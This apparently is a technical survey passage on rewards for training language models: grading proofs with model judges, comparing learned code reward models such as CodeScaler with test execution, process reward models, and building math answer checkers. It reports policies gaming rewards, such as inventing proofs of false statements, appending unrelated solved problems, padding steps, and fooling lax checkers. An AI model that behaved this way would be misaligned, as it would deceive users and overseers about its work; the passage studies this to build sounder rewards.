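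This case is less clear-cut than Gonzalez and colleagues suggest. An expert gave GPT-5 Pro just 0.25 on this problem. The model had recognised that the statement was false, but then "proved" another false claim, that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. DeepSeek-V3's comment endorses the same equivalence. DeepSeek-V3 deducted marks for a bad reason, but 0.75 may still have been too generous.

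As training rewards, such marks would discourage a policy from reporting a faulty problem and encourage it to invent a proof. Models already tend to do this. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 competition problems to make their statements false but still plausible. GPT-5 tried to prove 29% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 70%. The responses were sorted by a judge that could also see the original problem, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels in 95% of 240 cases. The judge only had to decide whether a response went along with the altered statement, which is much easier than finding the false step in a proof. This check also requires knowing that the statement is false, and nobody will know that about a faulty problem that has slipped into the training set.

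Partial credit can reinforce a bad proof even when the score is below the pass mark. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was once asked about spanning trees and submitted a proof about an unrelated, invented problem. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the proof 0.25 for being coherent. In a GRPO group where every other attempt got 0, that attempt would have the only positive advantage.

### Lean proofs as a test for judges

Experts disagree about some informal proofs, but Lean either accepts or rejects a formal one. *FormalRewardBench*, by Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (May 2026), tests judges on 250 pairs of Lean proofs for competition problems. One proof in each pair passes Lean's check, and the other is wrong in one of five ways, with 50 pairs for each. In one group of 50, the wrong proof is a corrupted version of a correct one. In the other four groups, Claude Opus 4.5 either added comments to a theorem-proving model's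 failed attempt or wrote a wrong proof from scratch.

A judge sees every pair in both orders and must prefer the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table lists five of the models with the percentage of pairs each got right.

| Wrong version | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof with one small change | 46 | 26 | 44 | 28 | 16 |
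| Failed attempt with comments defending it | 52 | 40 | 44 | 34 | 24 |
| Python program instead of a Lean proof | 72 | 38 | 96 | 100 | 48 |
| New proof with a typical mistake | 50 | 46 | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Long, elaborate wrong proof | 60 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Selene and CompassJudger are models trained to compare responses. They almost always rejected a Python program offered in place of a Lean proof, but they did badly when the wrong proof was long. CompassJudger gave the same answer in both orders for 76% of all pairs, so its 2% score on the long wrong proofs probably reflects a consistent preference for elaborate proofs rather than random choice. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B can write Lean proofs but seems unable to compare them. It chose the correct proof 95% of the time when that proof came first and 10% when it came second, so it nearly always picked the first proof.

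Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 59.8%, and reached 70.1% when it scored each proof separately. It also produced the flawed versions of the proofs, so its results may not carry over to other models' errors.

Ulusan and colleagues want learned judges to give partial credit to failed proofs, because Lean gives a nearly correct proof the same zero as a hopeless one. Their benchmark does not directly test whether judges can do this, because it never compares two failed proofs to see which came closer. Every pair contains a proof that Lean accepts, so Lean could already tell the two apart.

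### Dividing the judge's task

If judges struggle because they have to watch for everything at once, giving each one a smaller task should help. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, using IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequalities. The solver has to find the best constant in an inequality or the right relation between two expressions, and justify the answer. One judge checks the final answer, and four others each look for a single kind of flaw in the steps. The scores below are from the development set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a judge's detections that are right) and recall (the share of the cases it should detect that it catches).

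| Judge | What it checks | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | whether the answer is equivalent to the reference answer | 1.00 |
| Toy case | whether the solver generalised from a few examples | 0.91 |
| Logical gap | whether a step lacks a justification | 0.96 |
| Approximation | whether a rounded number replaced an exact one | 0.96 |
| Computation | whether the arithmetic is right, by running it as Python code | 0.80 |

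A single judge told to consider all of this at once agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The four specialised step judges average 0.91, and including the final-answer judge, which scored perfectly, raises the average to 0.93.

A solution has to pass all five judges, so neither average measures the accuracy of the overall verdict, which a developer would use as the reward. The judges' accuracies are 1.00, 0.91, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.71. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be right only 60% of the time. The overall verdict would be right more often than that, because one justified objection is enough to reject a flawed solution, but any false alarm would reject a sound one. The four categories also cover mistakes that are common in inequality proofs, and would need replacing for geometry or algebra.

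Barkallah and colleagues divide up the proof instead. Their method, pseudo-formalization, structures a proof like a formal one but keeps it in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules (*P*, *c*, π), where *P* lists the premises, *c* is the conclusion and π is the argument. Each module also names the earlier results it uses, and these references cannot be circular. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. In a final call, the model assesses the objections, discards trivial ones and gives a verdict on the whole proof. The amount of text in each check need not grow with the length of the proof.

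In the olympiad solution about the set *S*, the rewriting put the faulty lemma in its own module, next to the exact wording of the earlier result. The model then only had to compare "cannot contain both *d* and −*d*" with "all have the same sign", and it caught the error.

Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary model judge on three collections:

- On Hard2Verify, 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, both found about 90% of the false steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
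- On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed an error, it found more of the errors than the ordinary judge, but after eight runs both still missed roughly 40%.
- On 16 model-written research proofs with reports from expert referees, a single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, against 54% for the ordinary judge. About three quarters of the objections were justified in both cases.

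The last comparison is the most realistic, but it rests on only 24 errors, and the gap is about three errors. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to estimate how often the method rejects a correct proof. When rewriting a proof, the model may also fix an error without flagging it or add a new one. An optional check compares the rewritten proof with the original, and omitting it made the results on Hard2Verify worse. Even so, grading the rewritten proof in a single pass worked better than grading the original, so the explicit premises seem to help by themselves.

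### Accuracy in late 2026

General models have become strong graders without any of these aids. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in October on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad proofs with human grades. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. A model that accepted every proof, or rejected every proof, would score 50%.

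| Model | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7 | 83.1 |

The usefulness of a grader with 85% accuracy depends on how often the policy writes correct proofs. About 30% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are correct. If Claude Fable 5.1 errs equally often on correct and flawed proofs, about 29% of the proofs it accepts there are flawed. If the policy got 80% of its proofs right, only about 4% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. The reward is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the policy succeeds least often.

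Exact marks are harder to reproduce than a verdict of correct or incorrect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts and models mark the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical marks. Agreement between the experts was 0.76. With ordinary prompting and voting, models stayed below 0.70 even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

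Small judges can improve with better training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof both as a sentence and as Lean code, without telling it whether Lean accepted the code. They labelled every step before the first Lean failure as correct and the rest as incorrect. A second model helped remove proofs in which only the Lean code was wrong. Training on the roughly 10,000 remaining proofs raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's score on IMO-GradingBench from 53.8% to 66.4%. The same amount of training on PRM800K, a set of human step labels for solutions with a final answer, gave 57.0%. A longer training run reached 71.8%, still well below the commercial models.

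A developer can also reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a structured grading procedure cut false positives on written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false negatives rose and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority makes acceptances more trustworthy but rejects more correct proofs. The best cheap open-weight judges in that comparison matched the leading models on pass-or-fail agreement at 1 to 10% of the cost, so using several votes need not be expensive.

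Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share. On another test set of 200 proofs with step labels from Lean, all four commercial models in the table mislabelled the same 26 proofs, though some of the Lean labels for those proofs may be wrong. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit 60 steps that their procedure had marked as mathematical errors, it rated 26 of the 60 steps as sound. They attribute most of these to correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons.

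## Choosing between a learned reward and an executed check

In mid-2024, DeepSeek took the view that a reward model that misranks some programs could still make a better training reward than a test suite with gaps. It had dropped that view by January 2025, and later experiments suggest that both positions were partly right.

### From DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to DeepSeek-R1

In June 2024 DeepSeek released a programming model that it had trained with GRPO on about 40,000 problems in code and mathematics. Each code problem came with tests, but Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores as the reward instead of the results themselves. They explained that some problems had too few tests to cover every case, which made a pass a noisy sign of correctness. They expected a reward model to be more robust and to generalise better.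 Their evidence is a chart of results on two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, where training with the reward model clearly worked better than training with the test results directly.

A reward model trained on test results may judge some programs more accurately than the tests do. For example, the function `largest` skips the last number but passes its two-test suite. If loops that stop one element early fail the tests of many other problems, the reward model can learn to penalize them, and it may then give `largest` a low score even though this problem's own tests accept it. This helps only when the gaps are scattered across test suites, because the reward model also learns to accept any kind of error that most of the suites miss.

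The Allen Institute for AI released its Tülu 3 models in November 2024 and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For mathematics problems with known answers, a program checked the model's answer, and the result replaced the reward model's score.

Two months later, DeepSeek ruled out learned rewards for reasoning tasks, whether they score the whole response or its individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons: policies exploited neural reward models during large-scale training, and retraining those models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The paper supports the first reason with a chart in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. But the reward in that chart comes from a model of helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. The chart shows that training for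 helpfulness can damage programming ability, but the paper offers no evidence that a policy exploited a reward model for correctness.

DeepSeek had also created tests for 7,655 contest problems that had no public ones. It had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, then removed tests that correct submissions failed and selected ones that exposed incorrect submissions. This weakened the main argument for a reward model in 2024.

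The case for executed checks over a learned reward is that they are harder to exploit, cost less and need no retraining as the policy changes. But good tests are scarce, a pass-or-fail reward carries little information, and some code won't run on its own.

### CodeScaler against test execution

The most direct comparison comes from CodeScaler, a reward model for code that Zhu and colleagues published in February 2026. They trained policies on the same 24,000 problems from the DeepCoder collection, changing only the reward. Every problem in the collection has at least five tests and an official solution that passes them. The table gives the average percentage score on four programming benchmarks.

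| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Test execution | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

On the smaller policy, the two existing reward models end 7.68 and 3.82 points below test execution, and CodeScaler ends 1.55 points above it. A lead that small could be luck in a single training run. However, CodeScaler also finished ahead by 0.64 to 4.23 points in the other five comparisons, which used the larger policy or different training problems.

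CodeScaler is the Skywork model in the table, trained further. To get training pairs, Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 250 steps with test execution as the reward, and saved its eight attempts at each problem. They discarded the attempts from the first 100 steps. The rest gave 52,574 pairs, each with one passing and one failing program. They also added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem, so that a policy could not earn a high score with good code that ignores the question.

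CodeScaler's syntax check requires a single block of code that parses as Python. If *z* is the raw score, the final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + e^{z}) & \text{if the code passes the syntax check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm turns raw scores of −2, 0 and 4 into 0.13, 0.69 and 4.02. The result is always positive, so valid code always earns more than broken code, which gets 0. Without the logarithm, valid code might earn less, because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. Early in training, 32% of the raw scores were negative, and broken code would have earned more than all of those attempts.

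Most of CodeScaler's advantage over Skywork comes from the pairs. When Zhu and colleagues added the syntax check and the reward formula to the original Skywork model, the 8B policy's average rose from 29.33 to about 32.0. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it further, to 38.56.

### CodeScaler's debt to tests

These results don't show that a reward model can do without tests, because every label for an attempt at a DeepCoder problem came from running the tests. On DeepCoder, CodeScaler also scores new attempts at problems it saw in training. The CodeScaler approach used more computing power, too. The test-execution policy needed one training run, while CodeScaler needed a similar run to produce the pairs, then its own training, then a second run for the policy. Nobody knows how the test-execution policy would have done with the same total computing power.

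Four of the other comparisons are more favourable to CodeScaler. KodCode and rStarCoder are collections of synthetic problems with machine-written tests, and CodeScaler had not trained on either. Policies trained on their problems did 0.64 to 2.18 points better with CodeScaler's scores as the reward than with the collections' own tests. So a reward model can apply what it learned from good tests to problems with weaker tests.

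The quality of the original tests matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model from attempts at KodCode problems, labelled by KodCode's weaker tests, and compared all three rewards on rStarCoder's problems:

| Reward for training on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with labels from DeepCoder's tests | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
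| Reward model with labels from KodCode's tests | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the reward model trained on weak labels did worse than running the available tests. This counts against the argument in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* that a reward model compensates for gaps in the tests, although the gaps in DeepSeek's tests may have been more scattered than those in KodCode's.

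Zhu and colleagues also added 20,000 generated problems that had no tests, and used CodeScaler to score the attempts. They report a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model. Training on the DeepCoder problems alone gave 13.60 points, so the generated problems added about one.

The larger set also provides the clearest evidence that policies can break a reward model for code. With Skywork as the reward, responses became extremely long and the scores then fell rapidly. With AceCodeRM, performance declined steadily throughout training. Neither problem occurred with CodeScaler, and in a separate 650-step run on DeepCoder, its scores and the policy's pass rate rose together. This is encouraging, but the run was short compared with the 10,400 steps used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*.

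CodeScaler has a weakness that a longer run might expose. In groups where its top choice was wrong, the chosen program was on average 28% longer than in groups where the top choice was right. In one problem, the task was to find the fewest swaps between neighbouring balls that will bring all the black ones to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a program of 661 characters that moves the black balls to the left scored 7.53. A single test with the input `01`, a white ball followed by a black one, would have caught the error, because the longer program returns 1 although no swap is needed.

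### Rewarding individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than the whole. In principle, this lets the policy learn where an attempt went wrong, which it cannot learn from a test result or a final answer. But policies have exploited such models quickly and in several ways.

*PAPO* (2026) describes a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained only on step scores from a model judge. After 1,000 steps, it solved 2.4% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions. On harder problems, its responses were two to three times as long as those of comparison models and drifted off topic. In all three attempts at one number theory problem, the policy switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors. The judge rewarded tidy text that looked like mathematics, and the policy kept producing it.

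In *ScalePRM* (2025), the policy tried and failed to solve the given problem, then appended another problem with a finished solution. The reward model scored the whole response and gave it full marks. With two of the reward models, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell almost to zero. Training with a third, which scored only the outcome, also collapsed, but not until about step 400. When the reward gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the final verdict, the policy wrote more and more steps.

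The way a developer combines step scores affects how a policy can exploit them. If the reward is the sum of the scores, each additional true but useless step increases it. If the procedure subtracts an average score for every step, long solutions lose more, and the policy may end up writing one enormous step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports policies that did this, as well as policies that only planned a solution and policies that replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". It argues for judging a solution by its worst step. That removes the incentive to pad a solution, but a single correct step can still score well even if it doesn't solve the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy that wrote a correct opening step and then stopped.

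Adding checked rewards for some of the data does not reliably stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward. In the same study, every model tested exploited a step scorer trained on labelled steps, even when a checker also supplied rewards on 10% of the data. The checked rewards did not reliably delay the exploitation either. *Stop Summation* also combined step scores with a checker's reward, and training collapsed at step 365 in a run that doubled the weight of the step scores.

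These failures all occurred in mathematics, with small policies and judges. They still support DeepSeek's decision more directly than the chart in its own paper does.

### Using learned scores when every attempt fails

The best argument for a learned score is that GRPO gets no signal from a checker when all the attempts at a problem fail. *VeriGate* (2026) uses learned step scores only in those cases. When the checker accepts some attempts and rejects others, training uses the normal GRPO advantages, so the step scores can never favor a wrong attempt over a right one in the same group.

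This arrangement still depends on a good scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applied the same rule to 8,000 training problems and compared several step scorers on six mathematics benchmarks. A scorer trained on labelled steps left the policy less accurate on average than before training. Three others gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO. Only the paper's own method clearly beat plain GRPO, so ignoring the failed groups would have been better than using most of the scorers.

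HERO, a method from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses the reward model in every group but keeps it within limits. An answer checker first divides the attempts into accepted and rejected ones. Within each set, the method rescales the reward model's scores to a number *u* that runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts the attempt} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects it} \end{cases}$$

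Suppose α and β are both 0.1. If the reward model gives two accepted attempts scores of 2 and 6, and two rejected attempts scores of 1 and 5, the rewards are 0.9 and 1.1 for the accepted attempts and −0.1 and 0.1 for the rejected ones. The rejected attempt that scored 5 still gets a much lower reward than the accepted one that scored 2. Accepted attempts are certain to get higher rewards than rejected ones only if α and β add up to less than 1.

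The limits have less effect than they appear to when the checker rejects every attempt. Four rejected attempts with evenly spaced scores would get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the highest-scoring attempt has an advantage of +1.34 however small α is. The reward model alone then determines the update, as in VeriGate. Unless the training code leaves it out, the same division would also cancel HERO's other component, a weight that multiplies all the rewards for a problem by up to 2 if the reward model's scores vary widely.

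On problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically, a policy based on Qwen3-4B-Base scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The differences are large, but a language model graded the answers because no checker could do so reliably.

Much of the gain may come from making up for a strict checker. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers and a reward model on 750 responses to such problems:

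| Judge or checker | Correct responses accepted (%) | Wrong responses accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest checker | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Best checker | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 |

At the higher threshold, the reward model does worse than the best checker in both columns. A developer using the strictest checker would gain more by replacing it than by adding a reward model.

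For code, a simpler way to soften the pass-or-fail signal is to give credit for the share of tests passed. None of the experiments covered here shows whether that makes a better reward for the policy. Relaxing the labels used to train a reward model did not help. When Zhu and colleagues counted programs that passed more than 70% of their tests as good, the resulting version of CodeScaler trained a policy that averaged 37.94, slightly below the 38.56 achieved without this change.

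### Speed, retraining and code that will not run

DeepSeek's point about resources concerned retraining reward models, but an executed check can easily be slower than a reward model at scoring answers. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, May 2026) found that running tests roughly doubled the training time of two ordinary language models, compared with simple checks of format and syntax. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its model's modest progress in software engineering to slow executed checks, which had prevented large-scale reinforcement learning in that area.

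Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler picks the best of eight programs ten times as fast as a method based on tests. On 467 problems, CodeScaler took 146 seconds and the test-based method took 1,496, of which 979 were spent writing the tests and 517 running them. A developer who already has tests should therefore expect scoring with CodeScaler to be about 3.5 times as fast. Step scorers can also be slow. In *PRPO* (2026), adding one made each training step 73% longer, and the scorer ran on eight GPUs of its own.

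A test suite never needs retraining, but a reward model may become less accurate as the policy's programs change. CodeScaler was trained on an 8B model's attempts and produced the best 14B policy without being retrained. However, both of those models belong to the same Qwen3 family as CodeScaler, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models often fail to improve policies from other families. Zhu and colleagues tested other families only with best-of-8 selection, where CodeScaler raised the share of problems solved from 15.9% to 21.8% for a Llama model and from 18.4% to 25.1% for a DeepSeek model. Selecting among finished programs tests a reward model much less severely than training does.

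A reward model can score code that cannot run by itself because it depends on a large project, a database or a particular machine. Paul and colleagues trained and tested their reward models on pairs from GitHub that did not need to be executed. Executed checks are also possible for real projects, but someone has to set up each environment and wait for the results. DeepSeek included 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub with unit tests.

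Static checking also avoids execution. A static checker applies fixed rules to the code's text, so it takes little compute and needs no training. Ouyang and colleagues used Pylint, which checks Python programs for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. Pylint gives a score out of 10, which they divided by 10 to get a reward. For comparison, they used the share of tests passed. Two of their four models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which fill in and revise many parts of a program at once instead of writing from left to right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

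| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Static checking | Test execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 78.7 | 85.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder | HumanEval+ | 78.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 33.4 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | HumanEval+ | 61.6 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder | HumanEval+ | 64.6 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
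| | LiveCodeBench | 17.4 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking with Pylint beats execution for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder. For Seed-Coder, the advantage is 0.6 points on HumanEval+, or one problem out of 164. The advantage is more convincing for DiffuCoder, but training with execution made that model worse on both benchmarks in the table, which suggests that something was wrong with the training rather than that Pylint is a good measure of program quality.

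We can infer little from this comparison about a long training run. All four models had already learned to follow instructions, and they trained on only 1,438 hard problems with a single random seed. Test execution hardly improved them, though it raised Qwen3-8B-Base by 12 points in the CodeScaler experiments. Matching test execution here is therefore only weak evidence that a learned reward works well.

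Pylint also scores code without considering the problem it is meant to solve. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a tidy function that returns `xs[0]` can score as well as a correct one, so a policy could in principle earn the full reward with clean but useless code. A static check is safer as an entry condition, like CodeScaler's syntax check, than as the reward to maximise.

### Which reward to use

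A developer should use tests as the reward if they run fast enough and, on a sample of the policy's own attempts, reject nearly all wrong programs and accept the correct ones. A reward model trained on the test results may add a few points in a second run, as CodeScaler did, but it should not replace the tests. Problems on which every attempt fails are best left out of training until the policy improves, unless a trial run shows that a particular scorer helps.

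When tests are poor, the first step is to repair them or drop the problems. Zhu and colleagues found that policies trained with DeepCoder's tests did better than policies trained with KodCode's (37.01 against 33.54 for the 8B model), although KodCode supplied nearly twice as many problems. If the developer needs the badly tested problems anyway, the evidence favours using a reward model trained on well-tested problems of the same kind. Training one on the poor tests themselves is risky. In mathematics, when a checker rejects many correct answers, the first step is to improve its matching rules. A combination of checker and reward model, such as HERO, is worth trying on the answers the checker still cannot compare.

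When the problems have no tests, the choice depends on whether similar problems do. If they do, the developer can label the policy's attempts at those similar problems, train a reward model on the labelled pairs, and use it on the untested problems after a syntax check. If they don't, an existing reward model is better than nothing. Even training with Skywork raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 24.96 to 29.33 on DeepCoder, and to about 32.0 with the syntax check and the reward formula. Such runs should be short and should keep the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, which Zhu and colleagues found useful for stability. DeepSeek similarly limited its reward models for general questions to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

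The developer should keep a few hundred problems with trustworthy tests out of training, whichever learned reward they pick. They can run the policy on these problems every 50 steps or so, and stop training when the reward keeps rising while the pass rate falls.

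## Building an answer checker for mathematics

To build an answer checker, a developer first picks math problems whose answers a program can compare. The developer then writes code that finds the final answer in a response, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer. The developer also has to check the reference answers for errors. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones because the policy wrote them in an unexpected form.

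### Choosing problems

A good problem for an answer checker has exactly one correct answer and few ways of writing it. "Find the sum" usually qualifies, but "Give an example of a polynomial with no real roots" doesn't, because it has infinitely many correct answers. Multiple-choice questions reward guessing, because a policy that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time.

An answer checker's accuracy also depends on the type of answer. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response from a language model. At least two people labelled every response. They then tested math-verify, a widely used open-source answer checker from Hugging Face. It judged 85.6% of the responses correctly when the answer was a number, 75.6% when it was an algebraic expression,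 55.0% when it was multiple choice and 51.6% when it was in words. A program that rejected everything would score 50%, so developers who want to use the last two types need other rules for them.

However, keeping only the easy answer types can leave a policy weaker on problems whose answers are hard to compare. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with simple answers, mostly plain numbers, and another on 5,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker often mishandles. Both runs used the same checker. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with hard-to-compare answers, the policy trained on simple answers scored 53.0% and the other scored 58.6%. The two training sets came from different collections, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

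### Finding the final answer

To extract the answer from its marked box, the code has to count opening and closing braces. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace turns `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` into `\frac{1`, and one that runs to the last closing brace may pick up unrelated text further down. The code also needs a rule for responses with several boxes, because a checker that accepts a match in any of them rewards a policy for listing guesses. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

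*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) measured how much each added rule helps. Each of its ten runs tested increasingly strict checkers on 120 wrong responses to simple arithmetic problems. A checker that took the first number in the response as the answer accepted 83% of them. Requiring a marker for the final answer cut this to 23%, and adding a tight numerical comparison cut it to zero. Rejecting responses with contradictory final answers made no further difference on these cases.

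Ray designed the wrong responses to fool careless checkers, so error rates on ordinary responses would be much lower. But training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including wrong responses that fool the checker. When Ray ran a simple search over response templates, a careless checker gave the resulting responses an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of them were correct.

Strict extraction can reject correct answers because it fails to read them. Ray compared math-verify with a stricter checker built on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Of 100 test responses, the stricter checker could read 76 and math-verify could read 90. Math-verify accepted ten responses that mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. The stricter checker accepted none of those ten, and it still accepted all 40 correct responses. A real policy writes answers in many more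 ways than this small test contained, so some of the responses the stricter checker couldn't read would probably be correct.

### Comparing the answer with the reference

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2, and the boxed answers from four attempts are `0.5`, `\frac{1}{2}`, `50%` and `0.49`. The following code compares each one with the reference in three ways.

```python
from fractions import Fraction
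import re

def normalise(answer):
    answer = answer.strip().rstrip(".").replace("\\%", "%")
    return re.sub(r"\\d?frac\{(\d+)\}\{(\d+)\}", r"\1/\2", answer)

def value(answer):
    answer = normalise(answer)
    if answer.endswith("%"):
        return Fraction(answer[:-1]) / 100
    return Fraction(answer)

def strict(answer, ref):
    return answer == ref

def symbolic(answer, ref):
    return value(answer) - value(ref) == 0

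def tolerant(answer, ref, tol=0.05):
    return abs(value(answer) - value(ref)) <= tol * abs(value(ref))
```

The strict checker compares the answer and the reference as unmodified strings. The symbolic and tolerant checkers first remove surrounding spaces and a final full stop, rewrite a LaTeX fraction with a slash, and convert the answer to an exact fraction, so that 0.5 becomes 1/2. The symbolic checker then requires a difference of exactly zero, while the tolerant checker allows a difference of up to 5% of the reference value.

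| Response | Strict | Symbolic | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0.5` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `50%` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `0.49` | rejects | rejects | accepts |

If these four attempts formed a GRPO group, only the symbolic checker would produce an update, because the other two checkers give every attempt the same reward.

The code divides percentages by 100, which suits a question about a probability. But if the question asks for a percentage and the reference is 50, it turns the response `50%` into 1/2 and rejects it. Existing checkers also differ in how they handle percent signs. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four checker configurations in September 2026. On 20 answers with a percent sign added, math-verify accepted all of them in its default setting and none in a setting that reads only plain expressions.

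For answers with roots or variables, a symbolic checker needs a computer algebra system such as SymPy. The checker subtracts the reference answer from the submitted one and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This works for equal answers written differently, such as √2/2 and 1/√2. However, the simplification can fail to reach zero even when the answers are equal. It can also stall, so developers set a time limit and treat a timeout as a rejection.

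Normalisation can also create errors. Deleting every space turns the mixed number 1 1/2 into 11/2, and deleting commas to handle 1,000 turns the pair 1,2 into 12. In both cases the checker may accept a wrong answer.

A tolerance of 5% is obviously too generous for this problem, but a much smaller one can fail as well. One of Xin's configurations compares the strings, then the numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then the expressions in SymPy. For a reference of 10,000 and an answer of 10,001, the relative difference is

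$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 10^{-4}$$

and the checker accepts. It accepted all 206 answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The other three configurations rejected every such answer. In a counting problem, an answer that is off by one is simply wrong, so a checker should compare whole numbers exactly and reserve the tolerance for problems that ask for an approximation.

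### Correct answers that rules reject

For the main test, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, about 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a space. Any rejected rewrite is therefore a false negative, so the test needed no human labels. The table gives the percentage of rewrites each configuration accepted, counting only the kinds it is meant to handle.

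| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| String comparison after normalisation, from the DeepSeekMath code | 95.2 |
| String, then number, then SymPy | 87.3 |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9 |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 |

String comparison ranked first partly because of the scoring. It rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but these cases did not count because it isn't meant to handle them. The second configuration accepted every rewrite it could read and crashed or timed out on the rest. The two settings of math-verify gave different verdicts on half of all the rewrites, so readers learn little about which checker a developer used if they know only the library's name.

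Difficult mathematics caused few of the failures. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in math-verify's default setting, which accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. Adding one line to the normaliser fixes this.

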